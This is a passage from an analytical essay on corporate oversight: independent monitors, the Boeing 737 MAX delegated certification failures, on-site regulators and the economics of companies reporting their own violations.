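The effect is smaller in absolute terms than the study's summary suggests. Gallo and colleagues express the reduction as 8 to 12 fewer violations per company, or 18 to 25 per cent of the average total of 46. But that total covers twenty years, and an average monitorship lasts 31 months. If violations were spread evenly, a company would have about six in that time, and the monitor would prevent one or two of them. That may still be worthwhile if one of those prevented would have involved a refinery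 fire. However, the researchers counted every violation equally and found no evidence that monitored companies paid smaller penalties per violation afterwards.

In the simplest version of the model, the companies that had been monitored still had about 9 per cent fewer violations after the monitor left. The margin of error runs from roughly 26 per cent fewer to 12 per cent more, so the data fit both a complete relapse and a substantial lasting improvement. The researchers conclude that companies return to their old level of violations, but it would be safer to conclude that nobody has shown a lasting benefit.

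### Did the monitor cause the drop?

Prosecutors were more likely to require a monitor when the company had paid a large penalty or had to change its board, and less likely when it had reported its own misconduct or had more independent directors. A company that had been through a severe scandal might have improved even without a monitor. Matching accounts only for the differences the researchers could observe. They calculated that unobserved differences would have to matter at least twice as much as the observed ones to explain the result.

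Violations fell during the monitor's term and then rose towards the comparison group's level. This timing supports the claim that monitors reduced violations, because the pattern is hard to explain by a new chief executive or a permanent change of strategy. Which companies got a monitor also depended partly on chance, because some administrations favoured monitors more than others.

Recorded violations may also have fallen because government inspectors inspected companies less while a monitor was there. Violation Tracker records misconduct that an agency found and penalised, so fewer inspections could reduce recorded violations without any change in behaviour. Gallo and colleagues tested this with visits by the Environmental Protection Agency and found no statistically significant drop. But among companies that the agency inspected at all, they estimated that inspections fell by a little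 under a quarter, about as much as violations did, and this estimate narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Inspections stayed low after the monitor left, while violations went back up, so less inspection cannot easily explain the whole pattern, though it could plausibly explain some of it.

Monitors could also raise the number of recorded violations by uncovering offences that would otherwise have stayed hidden. Penalties can come years after the misconduct, so some violations recorded during a monitorship must have occurred before it began.

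To find out how monitors produced the effect, the researchers counted how often executives used words related to ethics and compliance in the unscripted question-and-answer part of calls with investors. This measure rose by 24 to 28 per cent at monitored companies, relative to the others, during the monitor's term. The researchers report that it fell back afterwards, but their estimates for the later period are slightly higher and less precise than those for the monitor's term, so the data do not show that executives stopped talking about ethics. In any case, it is doubtful that such talk is a good measure of conduct.

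Monitors may have a more lasting effect when they have done the job before or stay longer. Both were associated with more lasting changes in the language executives used. The study found no such link with actual violations, but 59 monitorships may be too few to detect one. Only a quarter of the monitors had done the job before, while 72 per cent were former prosecutors.

The mix of cases in the sample matters even more for safety commitments, because the study does not directly test monitors appointed to make a plant, a ship or a product safer. Of the 59 monitorships, 27 followed foreign-bribery cases and none followed an environmental or employment case. Yet environmental and employment violations make up over 60 per cent of those the study counted, and the result barely changed when the researchers dropped violations of the same type as the original offence. A bribery monitor may have made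 managers more careful about everything, including chemical spills and workplace injuries.

The costs are easier to see. Gallo and colleagues estimate that a typical monitorship costs $30 million to $50 million including the monitor's team, or about 2 per cent of the average company's annual profit. They also found that companies whose monitors had left produced fewer and less valuable patents, though the statistical evidence is weak. A monitor might make a company cautious enough to give up some risky projects, which could be a benefit in certain kinds of research.

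Haugh and Chen argue that monitorships lack any agreed measure of success, and that a monitor should record how employees behave at the start, introduce a change and then measure again. Their proposal to reward monitors for proven results would give monitors a reason to find improvement, so someone else would have to do the measuring. Such measurement is still needed, particularly where a monitor's job extends to company culture. Veronica Root Martinez noted on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that Volkswagen's monitor, for instance, examined leadership and internal reporting as well as technical compliance.

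### HSBC and the secret report

Researchers have to rely on penalties and investor calls partly because they can seldom read the monitors' reports. Gallo and colleagues note that even the few reports that become public are often heavily redacted. A dispute over HSBC's report settled an important part of the law on public access to them.

In December 2012 HSBC entered a five-year deferred prosecution agreement and paid about $1.9 billion, after admitting that its weak controls had let drug traffickers launder money through the bank. The bank's monitor was Michael Cherkasky, a former New York prosecutor. Judge John Gleeson, who had approved the agreement and intended to supervise it, asked for Cherkasky's first annual report, and prosecutors filed it under seal in 2015. A customer with a complaint about his HSBC mortgage then asked Gleeson to release the report. In January 2016 he ordered a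 redacted version released. HSBC and the Justice Department both appealed.

The federal appeals court in New York reversed Gleeson's order in July 2017. The public has a right to see documents that help a court do its judicial work, but the appeals court ruled that Cherkasky's report was not one of them. It held that a judge has no continuing duty to supervise a deferred prosecution agreement unless someone shows that the prosecutors have acted improperly, so Gleeson could not make the report public simply by asking for a copy. Under this reasoning, prosecutors and the company largely control who else reads a monitor's findings during a settlement. By contrast, PG&E's monitor reported to a sentencing judge, who put many of the findings on the public record.

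HSBC and the prosecutors had serious arguments for secrecy. Employees may speak less freely to a monitor if they expect their words to be published, and a bank may hand over only what the agreement requires. A detailed account of gaps in money-laundering controls could also help criminals exploit those gaps before the bank closes them. Other companies worry about trade secrets. A monitor can reasonably promise to keep a witness's name or the location of an unrepaired weakness confidential.

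These arguments justify withholding particular passages better than they justify withholding a whole report permanently. A gap in a bank's money-laundering controls is no longer useful to criminals once the bank closes it. The argument about candour is strongest when a monitor depends on interviews. It is much weaker when the evidence comes from field inspections, such as those of the trees beside PG&E's lines, because publication does not change what an inspector can see on the next visit.

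Secrecy also disadvantages people outside the settlement. Investors and customers cannot tell whether the company resisted the monitor's recommendations, the public cannot tell whether prosecutors ignored a bad report, and other monitors cannot learn from the report. Ford and Hess describe the same problem among court-appointed trustees, who were an important model for corporate monitors. Courts appointed these trustees to clean up labour unions controlled by organised crime. The trustees published no reports and had little contact with one another, so each had to work out a strategy alone.

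Safety commitments often protect people outside the company, and if the monitor's report is confidential, those people depend on prosecutors to act on it. Publishing the monitor's methods, main findings and rejected recommendations, with time-limited redactions for sensitive details, would give them most of the information they need while reducing candour only modestly. The company should be able to request redactions, but someone else should decide whether to grant them.

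### When prosecutors ask for a monitor

The Morford memorandum set out principles for selecting and using monitors but gave prosecutors little help in deciding when a company needed one. Prosecutors were to weigh a monitor's potential benefits against its cost and its effect on the business. Later administrations have weighed these factors differently.

In October 2018 Brian Benczkowski, then head of the US Justice Department's Criminal Division, told prosecutors that many corporate settlements would not need a monitor and that any monitor's task should be tailored to the original problem. Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco was more favourable to monitors in 2021 and 2022. She called them an effective way to reduce repeat offences and told prosecutors to consider one in every case on its facts, particularly where a company's culture needed reform. She also wanted the department to publish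 how it selected them. Kenneth Polite, then head of the Criminal Division, updated its selection rules in *Revised Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (2023), keeping much of the substance of Benczkowski's version.

When the administration changed in 2025, the Justice Department paused existing monitorships while it reviewed them. Officials met separately with companies and their monitors, and asked the monitors to stop work and answer questions about their efforts and budgets, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Weighs Getting Rid of a Punishment That Companies Despise*. The commodity trader Glencore paid $142 million in 2023 and 2024 for two monitors appointed after foreign-bribery and price-manipulation cases. Their terms were set for three years, as Global Relay reported in *DOJ ends energy giant Glencore's monitorship early*, but a judge granted the department's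 request to end them sooner. Lynch and Prentice (2025) reported for Reuters that the department kept the monitors at TD Bank and at Balfour Beatty Communities, a military housing company.

The memorandum that Galeotti issued that May made monitors harder to justify. Before requiring one, prosecutors must consider four things:

- whether the company might commit another crime that significantly affects US interests
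- whether a regulator already provides enough oversight
- how well the compliance programme and culture work at the time of the settlement
- whether the company has tested its controls and can keep testing them itself

The memorandum's examples of serious crimes include foreign bribery, sanctions and tariff evasion, health-care fraud and support for drug cartels. The list is not exhaustive, but it omits workplace deaths, pollution and dangerous products. The second test would often weigh against appointing a monitor in safety cases, because railways, drug makers and power companies usually have a regulator. However, prosecutors should treat a record of crimes committed under that regulator as a reason to appoint a monitor. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *US Department of Justice Releases New Corporate Monitor Policy* (2025), listed the cost limits and compulsory three-way meetings among the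 memorandum's main changes.

In December 2025 Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche said a new department-wide policy should address the overuse of monitors, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy For All Criminal Matters* (2026). The Justice Department released the policy in March 2026, promising agreements without monitors to companies that narrowly miss the terms for avoiding charges. By July, lawyers Chemerinsky and McCarthy (2026), in *How DOJ Is Approaching Monitorship After Signaling Limits*, took the policy as a sign that prosecutors should impose monitors only in limited circumstances.

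Civil antitrust cases like Apple's may be an exception. Owen (2026), in *Recent Changes to Criminal Division Guidance Unlikely to Impact Antitrust Division Monitorships*, argued that the Criminal Division's concerns mostly do not apply to them, though he wrote for Guidepost Solutions, a consultancy with a commercial interest in monitoring work. The Antitrust Division has had a separate policy for selecting monitors in its criminal cases since January 2025, set out in *Selection of Monitors in Antitrust Division Criminal Cases* (Assefi, 2025).

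The department has since given more of the follow-up to its own staff. *Whistleblower program coming to DOJ's fraud division, McDonald says in memo* (Appel, 2026) reports that the department's Corporate Enforcement Section will oversee companies' compliance with criminal settlements. The fraud division also plans to reward people who report business fraud. Unlike monitors, prosecutors are not paid by the company, but they also do not spend two years inside it, so they will rely more on what the company and its employees tell them.

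Compliance Week's *DOJ guidance sets the bar for what prosecutors expect from SI compliance* (2026) reports that by early December 2026 the department had also published guidance on how prosecutors will evaluate compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use "super intelligence", its term for advanced AI. Prosecutors normally evaluate such programmes when deciding whether to charge a company and on what terms to settle.

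## What happens when a company's own staff do the regulator's checking?

Delegated staff are company employees who check their employer's products for the regulator as a regular part of their job, whereas a monitor comes from outside and leaves after two or three years. American aviation has relied on such staff for more than fifty years. The arrangement came under scrutiny after two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing's delegated staff had known of several warning signs about the software involved in the crashes, but no rule required them to tell the regulator.

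### How Boeing staff certify Boeing aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an aircraft's design before airlines can fly it. Someone must then certify that each finished plane matches the design and is safe. US law lets the FAA delegate parts of both jobs. For large manufacturers it mostly does so through Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), a programme it created in 2005. An authorised company runs a unit of employees who act for the FAA. They carry out inspections and tests, decide whether parts and systems meet the regulations, and issue certificates for finished planes.

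*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the fullest account of how this worked on the MAX. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote it after an 18-month investigation. Boeing appointed, paid and supervised about 1,500 delegated staff, while the FAA office overseeing them had about 45 employees. An FAA-commissioned review panel counted 24 engineers in that office, only six of them senior, and found two technical staff assigned to each Boeing aircraft programme.

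ODA also put Boeing managers and advisers between the unit's members and the FAA's specialists, partly to cut the number of questions reaching the agency. Under the older system, the FAA appointed engineers individually, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. An engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that people under the old one expected to lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. The engineer thought ODA had removed that check. The FAA can still dismiss people from the role, but it rarely does, and one earlier case took more than three years.

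The FAA intended to delegate routine, low-risk work and to keep anything new or critical to safety for its own engineers. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the design, it had delegated 79 of 91, including work on safety documents for new flight-control software that it had at first kept for its own engineers.

### What the FAA did not learn about MCAS

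The software, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), could move the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the plane's nose down without any command from the pilots. It relied on one of two sensors that measure the angle at which the plane meets the oncoming air, so one faulty sensor could set it off. On the Lion Air flight that crashed in 2018, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it.

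The House committee described four occasions on which Boeing's delegated staff knew something the FAA should have heard, or approved a plan that kept it in the dark:

- In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result "catastrophic". Several delegated staff later knew of this test, which cast doubt on Boeing's assumptions about how fast pilots would react.
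- In 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring more certification work and pilot training. A delegated employee approved the plan.
- In 2016, after a test pilot had trouble with repeated activations, a delegated employee asked whether airline pilots could counteract them. Boeing reviewed the question, decided that MCAS violated no real requirement, and made minor adjustments.
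- In 2017 a delegated employee knew that an alert meant to warn of disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft. Boeing did not class the alert as critical to safety, but the approved design required it to work.

In the 2016 case, the delegated employee spotted a real danger and raised it with Boeing colleagues, who explained it away. The employee was in much the same position as the valve engineer whose report goes only to the plant manager. Greater technical skill would not have helped, because the employee had no route for raising the concern with someone outside Boeing.

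Boeing also failed to tell the FAA's Boeing office about a much larger change, a March 2016 redesign of MCAS that gave the software more control over the stabiliser. The office found out only after the Lion Air crash. In the same month as the redesign, another FAA group, unaware of it, agreed to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation reported in June 2020 that Boeing had withheld key information about MCAS, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing 737 MAX Report May Boost Effort to Reform U.S. Airplane Certification* (2020).

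Boeing had given the FAA some information about MCAS, including documents that described the software as new, but the details were scattered among offices that did not share them. The agency made its first detailed analysis in January 2019, three months after the first crash. The review panel believed that if FAA engineers had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded a formal study of it, which would probably have exposed the danger. The panel was judging with hindsight, though its members were specialists in certification.

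The House committee concluded that the FAA had delegated too much and that Boeing's delegated staff could not act independently of the company. A February 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general (DOT OIG) was more restrained, but it also found that the unit's structure did not ensure independence. According to the audit, the FAA had seriously misunderstood MCAS even though both it and Boeing had followed the established certification process. An unfinished FAA review written between the two crashes had also judged Boeing's conduct compliant. On this evidence, stricter enforcement of the old rules would not have been enough, because those rules let delegated staff know about a hazard without reporting it to the FAA.

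### How much pressure the staff reported

Boeing surveyed its delegated staff in November 2016, at the height of the work on certifying the MAX, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. Of those who replied, 39 per cent perceived potential "undue pressure" and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. In its list of findings, the committee says that 39 per cent had experienced pressure, but the milder wording is safer to rely on. Two former leaders of the MAX programme told the committee they knew of the survey, but both dismissed the idea that undue pressure was a significant problem.

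Between October 2019 and February 2020, the non-profit research organisation MITRE invited all 7,147 members of the FAA's aviation safety staff to take part in a survey. Only a quarter did, so the results may overstate discontent. In the branch that certifies aircraft, 56 per cent of respondents thought outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions, and 54 per cent thought the FAA delegated certification work inappropriately. Across the whole safety staff, 49 per cent believed that nobody would act on safety concerns and so did not report them. However, 71 per cent believed their immediate manager supported safety.

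These surveys give a reason to distrust low complaint figures, since people who fear retaliation tend to keep quiet. They don't show how many certification decisions changed because of pressure.

Boeing's problems with the independence of its delegated staff began before the MAX crashes and continued after them. In a 2015 settlement of 13 enforcement cases, Boeing paid $12 million, and the FAA barred the two heads of the delegated unit from advocating for the company. HSToday reported that the FAA imposed further penalties because Boeing did not meet all its obligations under that settlement. Boeing also agreed to pay $1.21 million over two cases that alleged pressure on delegated staff or interference with their work. In 2021 the FAA interviewed 32 Boeing employees about the unit's independence and planned an anonymous survey of all 1,400 members, according to Stars and Stripes (2021). Boeing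 said it had reminded managers to respect that independence.

### Why regulators delegate anyway

The people who design a new aircraft usually understand it best. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* (2026), a blog post in favour of delegating checks to manufacturers, puts the FAA's certification engineers at roughly 400 and Boeing's engineers at 40,000 or more. These figures are approximate, but no plausible budget could close a gap that wide. An agency that tried would have to recruit many of its engineers from the manufacturers, at government salaries. Aviation authorities in other countries delegate for the same reason.

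Defenders of delegation can also point to the safety record. The FAA calculated in 2018 that deaths per 100 million passengers on US commercial flights had fallen by 95 per cent in twenty years. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines had one passenger death. Better pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control explain part of this, so the record cannot show that delegation is safe, though it does make it hard to argue that delegation is generally disastrous.

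The shortage of government engineers is a good reason to let Boeing's engineers check routine work, such as whether a familiar bracket meets an established standard. It is a much weaker reason to let them check software like MCAS, where the FAA had no settled standard and most needed to form its own view. The shortage also doesn't justify putting company managers between delegated staff and the agency. The FAA can use Boeing's expertise and still require anyone with a safety concern to take it directly to an FAA engineer.

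### Reform, and the return of Boeing's authority

Congress adopted much of this reasoning in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The act requires the FAA to approve the people a manufacturer picks for its delegated unit and to assign them agency advisers. Manufacturers must disclose information about safety-critical systems. The FAA may also impose larger civil penalties on companies that unduly pressure delegated staff, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

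An expert panel required by the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit's management, leaving fewer opportunities for interference, according to The Air Current. But the panel also found that some of the roughly 1,000 delegated staff did not clearly understand their mandate and feared retaliation for speaking up, according to AVweb's *Report Raps Boeing Internal Safety Oversight*. Two of the inspector general's fourteen recommendations from 2021 remain open. One is for the FAA to update its rule on changes to existing aircraft models to cover the addition of new technology, such as MCAS, which Boeing added to the 737, a design the FAA first certified in 1967.

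On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused door blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it in place, a fault in manufacturing rather than design. That October, DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) judged those processes ineffective. According to AIN's *DOT IG* (2024), the FAA did not use data to decide where to send its auditors, and it had not adequately ensured that Boeing and its suppliers could make parts matching the approved designs.

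The FAA had already taken back one important task it had delegated to Boeing, the certification of finished aircraft, for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. View from the Wing reports that officials tried to return the task to Boeing in August 2023, and that the inspector general later found they had used no objective criteria. For the 787, they had relied on only three inspections.

The FAA was more careful in the second attempt. From September 2025, it and Boeing issued certificates in alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) announced that after eight months it had seen "comparable production quality findings" from both, and that Boeing could certify all new MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026. FAA inspectors still audit the production line.

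Alternating the weeks was sensible because the factories and aircraft types stayed the same while the certifier changed. But the two teams were judging different planes, and Boeing knew which weeks were its own. The FAA's announcement also gave no defect counts. A stronger test would have FAA inspectors re-examine a random sample of planes that Boeing's staff had already passed. The comparison covered only the last step of production, so it is not evidence that design approval, where the MCAS failure happened, is sound. In November 2026 the inspector general opened another audit of how the FAA oversees manufacturers and their suppliers, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026).

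### A criminal settlement without a monitor

Prosecutors also chose to rely on Boeing's own account. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged the company with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA group that sets pilot training requirements. Boeing signed a three-year deferred prosecution agreement and agreed to pay over $2.5 billion in penalties and compensation (DOT OIG, *Semiannual Report to Congress*, 2021). Most of that money went to airlines that had bought the plane, and $243.6 million was a criminal penalty.

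Boeing's agreement with prosecutors did not require a monitor. Prosecutors attributed the company's deception of a regulator to two technical pilots, and said that it was not pervasive and that senior management had not facilitated it. Boeing had to improve its compliance programme, test it, report on it every year and meet prosecutors at least quarterly. For three years, the main evidence about the programme therefore came from Boeing itself, which had admitted the deception.

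The door panel blew off the Alaska Airlines plane two days before the agreement was due to expire. In May 2024 the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to design, implement and enforce a programme to prevent and detect fraud throughout its operations. Boeing said it had honoured the terms.

A monitor might not have noticed missing bolts, because the case concerned fraud, not factory work. But monitors assess whether a compliance programme exists and works, so one who reported annually could have warned prosecutors well before the term ended. Instead, prosecutors declared the breach only after the term had ended.

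In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty, pay a further fine, spend at least $455 million on compliance and safety, and accept three years of probation with an independent monitor. Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Fort Worth, Texas, rejected the deal that December. He objected to a clause on diversity in the choice of monitor and thought the terms gave the court too small a role. Following the monitor's recommendations would not have been a condition of Boeing's probation, so O'Connor could not have enforced them as Judge Alsup enforced his conditions on PG&E.

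The parties never submitted a revised plea. In May 2025 the Justice Department, under a new administration, signed a non-prosecution agreement worth about $1.1 billion, including credit for the penalty Boeing had already paid. The agreement replaced the monitor with a compliance consultant. In November 2025 O'Connor granted the department's request to dismiss the charge, though he disagreed that dismissal served the public interest. He noted that prosecutors had once thought Boeing's failures justified a monitor, and now trusted the company to fix them with a consultant it would choose. He believed the law gave him no power to refuse on those grounds.

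### Government inspectors who work on site

Regulators that do not want to depend on a company's staff can station their own inspectors at its sites. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants, normally at least two to a site. They are federal employees who work at the plant every day, can enter most areas unannounced, and watch tests and repairs as they happen.

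An inspector who spends years among the same people may come to see the plant as they do. This is one cause of regulatory capture, in which officials begin to serve the industry they oversee. The NRC therefore generally limits resident inspectors to seven years at one site, and forbids inspectors to own shares in the companies they regulate.

These rules protect independence but cannot guarantee that inspectors notice what matters. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a large cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Resident inspectors had known of symptoms, such as filters that kept clogging, but did not understand what they meant. Senior officials at NRC headquarters had also let the plant postpone a shutdown for inspection. The NRC's inspector general found that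 they had given heavy weight to sparing the owner the cost. Rotating the resident inspectors would not have changed that decision, because it was made at headquarters.

Senior FAA managers showed a similar weakness in their dealings with Boeing. The House committee found that they had overruled the agency's own technical experts in Boeing's favour, once over the MAX's rudder cables and once over lightning protection on the 787. The Senate Commerce Committee reported that, during the tests that cleared the MAX to fly again, Boeing "inappropriately influenced" a simulator exercise that the FAA itself was running on pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure.

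Bank supervision offers candid evidence of how daily contact with a company affects the people who check it. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York places teams of examiners inside the largest banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, it asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, why its supervisors had missed so much. His confidential 2009 report, which a government inquiry later published, described examiners who deferred to the banks and colleagues who were afraid to contradict their superiors. One person he interviewed reported seeing capture set in within three weeks of starting work. If that is typical, rotating examiners every few years is far too infrequent to prevent it.

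Carmen Segarra, a New York Fed examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs in 2011, secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations. ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts in 2014. In one, after a meeting about a transaction that troubled the team's leader, a colleague worried that pressing Goldman too hard might discourage it from sharing information. Because examiners depend on such cooperation, this kind of deference can feel to them like good judgement. Segarra also said her superiors had pushed her to soften a finding about the bank's conflict-of-interest policy, and that the Fed fired her when she refused. The New York Fed rejected her allegations, and the courts dismissed her lawsuit without deciding whether her account was true.

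Beim recommended hiring examiners willing to speak up and making it safe for them to disagree. The Federal Reserve shifted control over supervision of the largest banks towards a committee in Washington, so people who saw the bankers every day made fewer of the final decisions.

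## When do companies report their own failures truthfully?

Few regulators can afford to keep inspectors at every site, so they also ask companies to report their own violations, often in return for a smaller penalty. Under its March 2026 policy, for example, the Justice Department declines to charge many companies that come forward. A company's decision to report depends heavily on how likely it thinks the authorities are to find out anyway. Self-reports are therefore most trustworthy when an outsider could have discovered the same facts.

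### The arithmetic of owning up

The standard economic model comes from Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). In the model, a company knows it has broken a rule. If it reports the violation, it pays a reduced penalty, R, for certain. If it keeps quiet, the regulator catches it with probability p and imposes the full penalty, S, so the expected penalty is p × S. A company that cares only about penalties and does not mind risk reports when R is less than p × S.

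Suppose a chemical plant has skipped its valve tests, the full penalty is $10 million and the chance of detection is 10 per cent. Staying silent costs the plant $1 million on average, so it reports only if reporting would cost less than that. If outside checks raise the chance of detection to 50 per cent, the plant will report at any cost below $5 million.

A regulator could also get more reports by cutting R, the penalty for a violation the company reports itself, but a very low R can make breaking the rule profitable. If the plant saves $500,000 by skipping the tests and can confess for $200,000, it will skip them and confess. Kaplow and Shavell propose setting R at or slightly below p × S, the expected penalty if the company doesn't report. The company then has a reason to report, and breaking the rule costs it about as much as before.

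Self-reporting helps the regulator because it does not need to inspect companies that have confessed. Suppose it oversees 1,000 plants, of which 100 break the rule, and normally inspects 100 chosen at random. If all 100 offenders confess, it inspects a tenth of the other 900 and saves only ten inspections. The saving is much larger when the authorities know that something happened but not who did it. If an oil slick appears outside a busy port and the captain responsible reports it, they may not need to search every ship.

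In the model, the regulator must still carry out some inspections. If the chance of detection, p, is zero, a silent company faces no penalty, so a company that cares only about penalties will not confess if it must pay even a small one. The discount for confessing must also be large when detection is unlikely. At a 10 per cent chance of detection, the regulator must take at least 90 per cent off the full penalty. Kaplow and Shavell observed that real discounts were often modest even when offenders had a good chance of escaping detection, and they gave this as one reason companies stay silent.

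They also suggested that a company may not report a violation because it underestimates the risk of getting caught, does not realise that a chemical it uses is on the regulated list, or knows that its own violation is unusually hard to detect. The last reason is especially troubling for safety. A regulator usually sets R with the average offender in mind, while each company knows something about its own chances of getting caught, so the violations that go unreported will tend to be the ones that are easiest to hide.

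Inspectors also miss some violations at the plants they visit. If they visit a tenth of plants but miss half the violations they look for, the chance of detection is 5 per cent and the limit on R falls from $1 million to $500,000. The resident inspectors at Davis-Besse, for instance, saw the clogged filters but did not recognise what they meant.

### Costs and motives outside the model

A company often stands to lose more than the official penalty. A confession can bring lawsuits from neighbours, lost customers and a lower share price. Suppose these losses total L whenever the violation becomes public, whoever reveals it. Reporting then costs R + L for certain, while silence costs p × (S + L) on average. The company reports only if R is below p × S − (1 − p) × L.

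The table shows the effect when the full penalty is $10 million and L is $3 million.

| Chance of detection | Limit on R, counting penalties only | Limit on R, counting lawsuits and lost business too |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 million | Below zero: the regulator would have to pay the company $1.7 million |
| 50% | $5 million | $3.5 million |
| 90% | $9 million | $8.7 million |

When detection is unlikely, even complete forgiveness from the regulator may not persuade a company to report a failure, because reporting can still expose it to lawsuits. Reporting may also commit the company to expensive repairs that it could otherwise put off. Better outside checks encourage reporting because they make a company that stays silent more likely to face both the penalty and the lawsuits. A company also has more reason to report early if it expects a cover-up to make the damage worse, as it may when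 a jury learns that managers knew about a fault for years.

The model treats the company as a single decision-maker, but a manager who would lose her job over the missed valve tests may hide them even if a confession would save her employer money. Other employees may report something the company wants to conceal, as the engineer on the *Caribbean Princess* did. Professional duty can explain a decision like his better than any discount offered to his employer. Because employees may report failures, managers who calculate p from the number of government inspectors may set it too low.

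### What companies disclose to the EPA

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered a version of this bargain on a large scale since 1995. Under its Audit Policy, the agency waives the part of the fine based on a violation's seriousness if the company finds the problem itself, reports it promptly and corrects it. The agency can still recover what the company saved by breaking the rule. In the model's terms, R is often close to zero, so companies ought to report almost everything they find.

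Companies mostly report minor violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared violations that companies disclosed under the EPA's self-audit policy with those the agency found through ordinary enforcement. The typical disclosed violation was relatively minor, and more likely to involve missing or late paperwork than emissions. We would expect this pattern if fear of lawsuits and repair costs keeps companies from disclosing serious pollution.

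The policy's rules probably account for some of the difference. A company cannot use it for violations that cause serious harm or for those it finds through legally required monitoring, and many factories have to monitor their emissions. We therefore cannot infer from the comparison how many serious violations companies found and did not report. But it does show that the number of disclosures alone is a poor measure of the policy.

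Even a minor disclosure might be useful if it identifies a company that polices itself well. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies which disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve their legal compliance and environmental performance. Regulators had meanwhile shifted inspections and enforcement away from these companies, and Toffel and Short concluded that the companies deserved the reduced scrutiny.

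That is the most encouraging evidence for self-reporting, but an earlier version, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2008), found a statistically significant improvement only among plants with clean past records. It found no evidence of improvement at plants with worse records. A self-report could therefore help a regulator identify the best of the clean plants, but it could not show that one of the others had reformed. To interpret a self-report, the regulator needed the plant's compliance history, much of which comes from the regulator's own inspections.

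The finding also does not establish that disclosure caused companies to pollute less. A company that has just hired a competent environmental manager may both disclose old violations and reduce its pollution. This matters more to a regulator hoping to improve the worst plants by encouraging disclosure than to one deciding only where to send inspectors. Studies also disagree about whether recent inspections make companies more likely to use the policy, so the model's central prediction has only mixed support here.

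### Responsible Care: a safety programme without outside checks

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme relied on peer pressure instead of reduced fines. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Polls showed that most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies. The Chemical Manufacturers Association started Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

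Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required each company to reduce its waste but let it choose its own target. Every year the company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. Nobody outside the company had to verify the report. When King and Lenox studied the programme for *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

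There were still reasons to think the program might work. Chief executives met regularly, and those with the worst records might be embarrassed in front of their competitors. Companies could also teach one another cheaper ways to cut waste, and managers might come to regard safety as part of their job. But a company could join to improve its reputation and do very little.

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Roughly 130 of the companies belonged to the programme at the start of the 1990s and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox added up each plant's reported releases of 246 toxic chemicals, giving more weight to the more dangerous ones, and compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of that size in the same line of business.

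Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of the programme. After 1990, members also improved more slowly than non-members, measured against others in their industry. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, this gap was no longer statistically significant. They were right to be cautious about saying that the programme made members worse, but they could say more confidently that they had found no sign that it made members better.

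Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully report steady progress every year while falling behind companies that had promised nothing. A chief executive's signed report would not have revealed this gap, which researchers could find only with comparable figures for the whole industry.

The plants reported those figures themselves, and the EPA did not measure most of the releases. Federal law required the reports and fixed their format, so they were far better than the programme's self-assessments. But if members reported their emissions more carefully than other companies did, they would have looked dirtier by comparison than they were. King and Lenox acknowledged this possibility.

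They contrasted the programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body through which American nuclear operators check one another's plants. The institute had twice given the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its own critical assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the commission ordered a shutdown. Operators therefore knew that a bad review by their peers could reach a regulator with legal power over them. There were also fewer nuclear companies, and they competed less fiercely, so sanctions may not be the only reason their scheme worked better.

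By the late 1990s, the chemical association was moving towards outside verification. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King looked back on the research and observed that the more successful industry programmes often have third parties check compliance.

### Cleaner air on the days that count

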